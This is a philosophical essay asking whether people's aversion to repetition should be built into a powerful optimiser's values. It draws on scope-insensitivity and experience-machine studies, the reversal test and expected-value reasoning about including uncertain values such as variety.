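Even a perfectly worded rule against repetition would do harm if people's dislike of repetition were only a quirk of the human mind. People have many strong reactions that nobody would want a powerful optimiser to act on, and one of them closely resembles boredom.

### A hundred films and a hundred lives

Wei Dai (2009), in *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity*, asks how much you would pay to see a film once or a hundred times, and how much you would pay to save one stranger's life or a hundred. Hardly anyone would pay a hundred times as much in either case. People accept this as boredom when it concerns the film, but call it scope insensitivity when it concerns the strangers, and often regard it as a mistake. Yudkowsky treats boredom as one of the most precious human qualities and scope insensitivity as a failure to multiply, and Wei Dai asks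 what justifies the difference.

Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a survey that asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Wei Dai suspects that this insensitivity to number is an adaptation, like boredom, rather than bad arithmetic, because it starts with numbers as low as two and brains have no trouble multiplying in other contexts.

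If so, something other than faulty arithmetic has to explain why only one of them is a mistake. The simplest explanation is that one person watches all the films, while each life belongs to a different person. The viewer gains little from the hundredth viewing, but the hundredth stranger gains as much from being rescued as the first did. One of Wei Dai's readers objected that the proper comparison would be saving the same person a hundred times. But a man who falls into a river a hundred times has as much to lose the last time as the first, so his potential loss seems to matter, rather than whether he has been rescued before.

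Another explanation, from Wei Dai, is that people value watching a film only for the good feelings it gives them, so its value really falls when those feelings fade. A rescuer's feelings fade too, but many people think the value of a rescue never depended on them. This explains ordinary behaviour well, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to put boredom into a value specification. If the hundredth viewing is worth less only because it is less enjoyable, then a person loses nothing when her mind changes so that she enjoys it as much as the first.

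Another of his readers tried to treat films and lives alike by supposing that the value of both grows with the square root of their number. A hundred viewings of a film are then worth ten times as much as one. But saving a hundred strangers adds a hundred to a population of about 8 billion, where the curve is almost straight, so the hundredth life is worth only about six parts in a billion less than the first. This gives the right answer about rescues for a bad reason, because it also implies that a life in 1800, when there were about a billion people, was worth nearly three times as much as a life today.

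So the explanation based on loss is the best one. Scope insensitivity is a mistake because the people or birds we overlook lose as much as the others do. It is much less clear that anyone loses anything in the civilisation that repeats the same hour.

We can check any proposed test of bias against two cases where most people are confident of the answer. They think that sympathy is worth keeping and that paying almost the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 is a mistake. A test that can't tell these cases apart is unlikely to settle whether boredom is a safeguard or a bias.

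### Changing the setting in the other direction

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The paper cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and again under 6 per cent chose the other group's service.

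The reversal test applies to anything that comes in degrees. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase it or to reduce it, she believes that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels can have that property, so she needs to explain why the present one does. If she can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but they also mention the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried in a report that very long lives might be worth less but didn't want to make lives shorter.

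Hardly anybody would like to get bored a little more easily, but some people would like to get bored a little less easily. Wei Dai mentions a music lover who regrets that his favourite piece no longer moves him as it once did, and a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. The test shows no bias in people like these, because it points to a possible bias only in people who would resist a small change in either direction.

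Such people might argue that natural selection has already found the best level of boredom. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the heart relative to the body, because the heart does much the same job as it always did. The argument is weak for boredom, because a level that suited people who had to search for food need not suit people who have everything. They could also appeal to risk, since a civilisation that was slower to get bored might settle for something second-rate, and nobody knows how large a change that would take.

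Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the *double reversal test*. Suppose that people's tendency to get bored is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A pollutant threatens to raise it to 6, so everyone takes a permanent treatment that lowers it by 1. Years later the pollutant disappears, and the figure drops to 4. If people wouldn't take a drug to get back to 5, that is a reason to think the treatment would have been worth having even without the pollutant. Many people probably wouldn't take the drug if the only effect they had noticed was that they still liked their favourite songs.

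But the story can be repeated, as Bostrom and Ord do with intelligence. They suggest there is no stage at which people should refuse to go on. With boredom, five rounds would bring everyone down to 0, and anyone who objects to the repeated hour would want to stop before then. She would prefer 1 to 0 whichever she was used to, so status quo bias can't explain her preference.

The test is therefore useful for deciding how much boredom people should have, but not whether they should have any. Bostrom and Ord say it is less conclusive for very large changes, and abolishing boredom would be one. It also can't distinguish sympathy from scope insensitivity. Many people would like to be a little more sympathetic and a little more responsive to large numbers, so they pass the test on both.

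### Where the aversion came from

Another way to challenge an attitude is to explain its origin. If natural selection would have given people an aversion to repetition whether or not variety had value, then their aversion is no evidence that it does. Ancestors who left a nearly empty berry patch to look for another ate better than those who stayed, and they would have done so even if variety had no value.

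The philosopher Sharon Street set out the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against the view that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A defender of this view could say that this influence had nothing to do with what is really good, but then it would be an astonishing coincidence if people's values were anywhere near right. Or the defender could say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect what is good. Street thinks that is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that certain attitudes led people to behave in ways that left more descendants.

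Defenders of boredom can reply that sympathy has the same kind of origin, since parents who cared about their children's suffering had more surviving children. The objection also applies to hedonism, because people enjoy sugar and hate burns for equally practical reasons. If a useful origin were enough to discredit an attitude, almost nothing would be left to put into a value specification.

Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the creatures doing the valuing, not that people's values are worthless. If she is right, an origin in the search for berries doesn't count against the value of variety, as long as people still care about variety when they consider it alongside everything else they care about.

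An attitude's origins give people a reason to distrust its details. Bostrom and Ord use the example of a sweet tooth, which helped people when food was scarce and harms them now that chocolate bars are everywhere. They add that a capacity for cruelty may have helped some people to leave descendants. Conditions that no longer exist probably did much to set the point at which a person gets tired of a piece of music, so there is little reason to copy that exact point into a specification. This is a reason to adjust the aversion to repetition rather than remove it.

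### Differences between people

An attitude may also look arbitrary because people differ in it. If well-informed people in similar circumstances disagree about whether something matters, it is less likely to be something that everybody has reason to want. This counts against boredom, because people disagree about whether repetition is bad. Hanson remarks that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way, and Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever.

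People differ in how easily they get bored, but a defender of boredom as a safeguard can reply that they also differ in sympathy. Some people have almost none, and we don't conclude from this that cruelty is only a matter of taste. Differences in degree are even less of a problem, because a woman who wants to try a new restaurant every week and a man who wants to try one every year both want some change.

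It is also hard to tell whether people differ in their values or only in their circumstances. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked people in the United States whether they would permanently enter a machine that gave them wonderful but unreal experiences. Those who had been depressed during the past week were more likely to say yes, as were those interested in virtual reality. A depressed person may value reality as much as anyone else but have more to gain from leaving it. Weijers tested many traits and says he hadn't yet corrected for this, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, someone who says she would happily repeat one hour for ever may also say so because her other hours are bad.

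People differ in how much novelty they want, and this variation is most useful as a warning against a single standard. If one person is happiest when 5 per cent of her evenings are new and another when half of them are, a rule that gives everyone the average will suit neither of them.

### What people would keep after reflection

A better test is whether people would keep an attitude if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about how it fits with their other values. John Rawls called the end point of such thinking *reflective equilibrium*. To reach it, a person works back and forth between her judgements about particular cases and her general principles, changing whichever seems less secure, until the two agree.

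This test can distinguish sympathy from scope insensitivity. People who think about their sympathy for a sick friend usually want to keep it. But when people learn that they offered a hundredth as much per bird when there were more birds, they rarely try to defend the difference, because they had wanted to help the birds. Some people might still decide that a thousand lives are worth less than a thousand times one life, but they would have a reason and wouldn't just be reacting to a picture of one bird.

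The results for boredom are mixed. The music lover and the wife would get rid of theirs if they could, but few people wish they could watch the same quiz show forever. Wei Dai bets that people who reflected carefully would reduce some of their boredoms but not remove them all. He also expects they would become more sympathetic, but not enough to value every stranger's life in full proportion.

He also warns against removing boredoms one at a time. Suppose a man who loves chess gives up only his boredom with it. Everything else he does still becomes boring eventually, so he may end up doing nothing but playing chess. Each change could look like an improvement and still lead to a life he would have refused at the start. People therefore have to reflect on their boredoms together.

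The test's result depends on who is reflecting, which is a weakness. A woman who lost her capacity for boredom last year could consider the question just as carefully as anyone else and find no reason to want it back. But the same problem arises with a man who lacks sympathy, and it can't be avoided, because people can only reflect using values they already have. The more practical problem is that people have to imagine lives nobody has lived, and they may imagine them wrongly.

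### A reason from outside

An attitude is also more credible if there is a reason for it that would persuade someone who doesn't share it. Sympathy meets this standard because a man who feels nothing for a drowning stranger can still understand that drowning is terrible for the stranger. There is no such reason for scope insensitivity. If people care little more about saving many birds than a few, nothing about the additional birds explains why they should count for less.

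Even a hedonist could accept some reasons of this kind for wanting variety. Suppose that ten kinds of hour all seem excellent, but each has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless because of an unnoticed flaw. A civilisation that repeats one kind for ever has a 10 per cent chance of having no value at all. If it divides its time equally between all ten, and the flaws are independent, that chance falls to one in ten billion. The expected value is 90 per cent of the maximum in both cases, so the argument works only for people who would give up some expected value to avoid the worst outcome. A similar reason is that boredom can help detect overlooked problems.

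But these reasons support variety only as a means. If people became certain that one kind of hour had no hidden flaw, they would no longer need the other nine as insurance. It is much harder to find an outside reason to value variety for its own sake, because the people who repeat the hour, unlike the drowning stranger, have no complaint.

A defender of variety can answer that no terminal value can be justified by appeal to something else, because it would then be valuable for the sake of that thing. A hedonist, for example, can defend pleasure only by asking people to consider what it is like. The defender's reply is fair, and it puts variety in the same position as beauty. Many people think it would be bad to destroy a beautiful planet that nobody will ever see, though they can't name anyone who would be worse off.

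If so, the case for variety as a terminal value depends heavily on the intuition that the repeated hour would be a terrible waste. Philosophers have checked how reliable some similar intuitions about other strange and pleasant lives are.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick invented the best-known example in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version. A machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. You won't remember entering it. Other people can use the machines too, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide them, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. For decades philosophers treated the example as a decisive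 objection to the view that only pleasure makes a life go well.

Felipe De Brigard doubted that people refuse the experience machine because they value reality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine that they had been in one all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives, but only 13 per cent did when they were told they were really in a maximum security prison. They split evenly when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Far more of them should have left if people cared mainly about reality, so De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they already knew.

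Each version had only 24 respondents, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points. Other surveys used larger groups. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) asked students about Nozick's original example and several altered versions. In the version he considers least biased, they had to advise a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made both of his possible futures equally happy.

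| Choice | Respondents | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave it for prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Leave it for wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who would be happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 45% |
| Advise Boris, who would be equally happy in either (Rowland) | 81 people online | 90% |
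| Enter a machine alone (Weijers, 2018) | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own (Weijers, 2018) | 101 people online | 32% |

Three changes explain the gap of about 40 points between Nozick's question and the first question about Boris. Rewriting the story to remove distractions accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and making neither life the familiar one for 12. Only the last 12 points are clearly due to status quo bias.

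Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that people who leave De Brigard's machine also lose everyone they know. In Weijers's 2018 survey, the share who would stay in reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent once their family and friends had gone into machines of their own. Many people who seemed to be choosing reality were apparently choosing the people in it. Wanting to be with them isn't a bias, but it isn't the value that Nozick thought he had found either.

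Rowland argues that the first question about Boris was unfair to reality because it offered him far more pleasure in the machine. Someone could value reality a great deal and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But they also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote anything to suggest they would have given that answer.

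So people's preference for reality seems genuine but weaker than Nozick's question made it look. De Brigard isn't convinced, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he still points to status quo bias and risk aversion.

These surveys are about reality, not variety, but they suggest two problems with intuitions about the repeated hour. People often change the example without noticing. In Weijers's first study, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Similarly, readers who are told that nobody in a civilisation can get bored may still imagine how bored they would be. Philosophers don't seem to do any better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the example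 in a similar way, against 39 per cent of other people.

The other problem is that small details have large effects on people's answers. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives the same pleasure, the share who would accept rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill leaves people in contact with the world, so it isn't quite the same choice, but it also sounds less like science fiction. Descriptions of bored or blissful utopias tend to include electrodes, vats or identical clones, and these details may account for much of how people react.

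A survey on variety could copy Rowland's method. Respondents would choose between two equally happy lives for Boris, one full of different things and the other a single hour repeated again and again, after being told that he won't notice the repetition. If nearly everyone chose the varied life, boredom could not be the explanation. But they might choose it only because Boris would lose no happiness. To find out how much they valued variety, the survey would have to make the varied life 10 per cent less happy, then 20 per cent, and record when they changed their minds.

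### Predicting a life and reading about it

People also regularly overestimate how long their emotional reactions to an event will last, according to evidence Bostrom and Ord mention. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that young academics expected to be unhappy for years if they failed to get tenure, but those who had failed were about as happy a few years later as those who had succeeded. Someone who reads about a perfect world and expects to be miserable there may likewise be underestimating how well they would adapt.

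People may overestimate how much variety they will want. In 1990 Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks for three weekly classes. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose week by week. Most people wanted their favourite again when the time came, so those who planned ahead probably expected to want more change than they did. Someone imagining a thousand years of the same pleasures is planning much further ahead and may make the same mistake. But a week is long enough to make a snack attractive again, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would enjoy eating it every hour.

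Stories cause a different mistake, because a plot needs something to go wrong. George Orwell complained in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943) that writers are good at describing hell and hopeless at describing happiness, and that nearly all their perfect societies sound like places nobody would want to live. Perfection may be dull to live in, or only dull to read about. Most people would be glad to have a happy childhood and twenty years of a good marriage, though either would make a tedious novel.

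A reader of a utopia, unlike an inhabitant, gets through a century in a paragraph and wants the characters to have problems she would never wish on her own children. It is better to ask whether she would want her daughter to live there, because that removes the demand for a plot. The question may well change her mind about a peaceful world with plenty to do. It seems less likely to change her mind about a life of one repeated hour, which many parents would probably still not want for a child, though they might be imagining that the child would be bored.

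### Including variety as insurance

A reasonable person could still be unsure whether variety matters for its own sake. An optimiser has to act despite this uncertainty, so perhaps its designers should treat variety as insurance in case it does.

Suppose that the best possible future is worth 100. If variety doesn't matter, including it wastes 10 per cent of that, leaving 90. If variety does matter, leaving it out loses 90 per cent, leaving 10. Let *p* be the designers' credence that variety matters, meaning how probable they think it is. The expected values are:

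including variety: 100*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 + 10*p*

leaving it out: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*

Including variety and leaving it out are worth the same when *p* is 0.1, and the designers should include it if *p* is any higher. When *p* is 0.2, including it is worth 92 and leaving it out is worth 82, so they should include it even if they think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is pointless.

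More generally, if including a value costs *c* when it doesn't matter, and leaving it out costs *L* when it does, they should include it whenever:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

The threshold depends on the assumed loss. A loss of 90 per cent is roughly Yudkowsky's view, on which a future without variety is worth almost nothing. If variety is only a bonus, and the repeated hour keeps five-sixths of the value of the varied future, *L* is about 17 and the threshold rises to about 38 per cent. Each view needs its own credence, so it would be a mistake to combine the large loss from Yudkowsky's view with the high credence from the weaker and more plausible view that variety matters somewhat.

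The calculation also assumes that the 100 points on one view of value are worth the same as the 100 points on the other, but there is no agreed way to convert between the hedonist view and the variety view. If a point on the variety view counted for only a tenth as much as a point on the hedonist view, the threshold would be about 53 per cent.

Whether a preference for variety is a safeguard or a bias doesn't matter when variety doesn't reduce happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if lives inside and outside the experience machine would be equally happy, it makes sense to choose the real one. Nobody should be completely certain that only pleasure counts, so this holds even if reality is very unlikely to matter. Designers choosing between two equally happy futures could pick the varied one for the same reason.

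### How many values to insure

But the same reasoning works for any value that somebody takes seriously. Religious worship, wilderness, national traditions, the survival of every language and contact with reality could all qualify. Suppose there are twenty such values, each with a credence of 11 per cent, and including each one reduces the achievable value by 10 per cent. Each is then just above the threshold, although on average only about two of the twenty would matter. If the reductions compound, including all twenty leaves only about 12 per cent of the achievable value when none of them matters.

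The calculation alone doesn't correct this. If the losses compound too, and the twenty values are independent, the expected value is about 16 per cent with all of them and 12 per cent with none. Including all twenty is therefore still the better choice in the calculation, though most of the value is lost either way.

Some of the candidates also conflict. Suppose the designers give 20 per cent credence to the idea that variety matters, and 15 per cent to the opposite idea, that constancy matters and a varied future would lose 90 per cent of its value. The second idea isn't absurd, since many people admire lifelong devotion to one person or one craft. A varied future then has an expected value of 80 and a constant one 82, so the constant future comes out ahead even though variety has twice the credence it needed before. Anyone who insures against leaving out a value therefore has to consider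 the chance that its opposite matters.

Designers can use the tests for bias to help limit the list of values, as long as they use them to set credences and don't require a value to pass every test. A value that people would keep after informed reflection, and that has at least some outside support, deserves more credence than one somebody has just thought of. For example, the view that every planet should have an even number of trees would get almost no credence.

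If leaving out a value can't lose more than everything, *L* is at most 100, so a value that requires giving up 10 per cent always needs a credence of at least 9 per cent. Without that limit, someone could demand almost any sacrifice by claiming that his favourite value was a billion times more important than all the others. But the limit holds only if every view of value uses the same scale from 0 to 100, and nobody knows how to justify that assumption.

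A budget would be simpler. Designers could set aside 10 per cent of the future's resources for all the uncertain values and use each part where it prevents the largest expected loss. Variety might get a share under this rule, because a small amount of it may prevent a large loss. If giving up 1 per cent of the achievable value secured enough variety to prevent a loss of 60 per cent, it would be worth doing at any credence above 1.6 per cent that variety matters.

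Waiting before deciding whether variety matters may be the least wasteful way to guard against a mistake. Suppose a civilisation expects to last a trillion years and keeps its life varied for the first million, while people try different ways of living and argue about them. If this makes each of those years 10 per cent less good than it could have been, and people then decide that variety never mattered, they have lost one ten-millionth of what they could have had. This works only if the optimiser can't make the choice permanent before they have finished.
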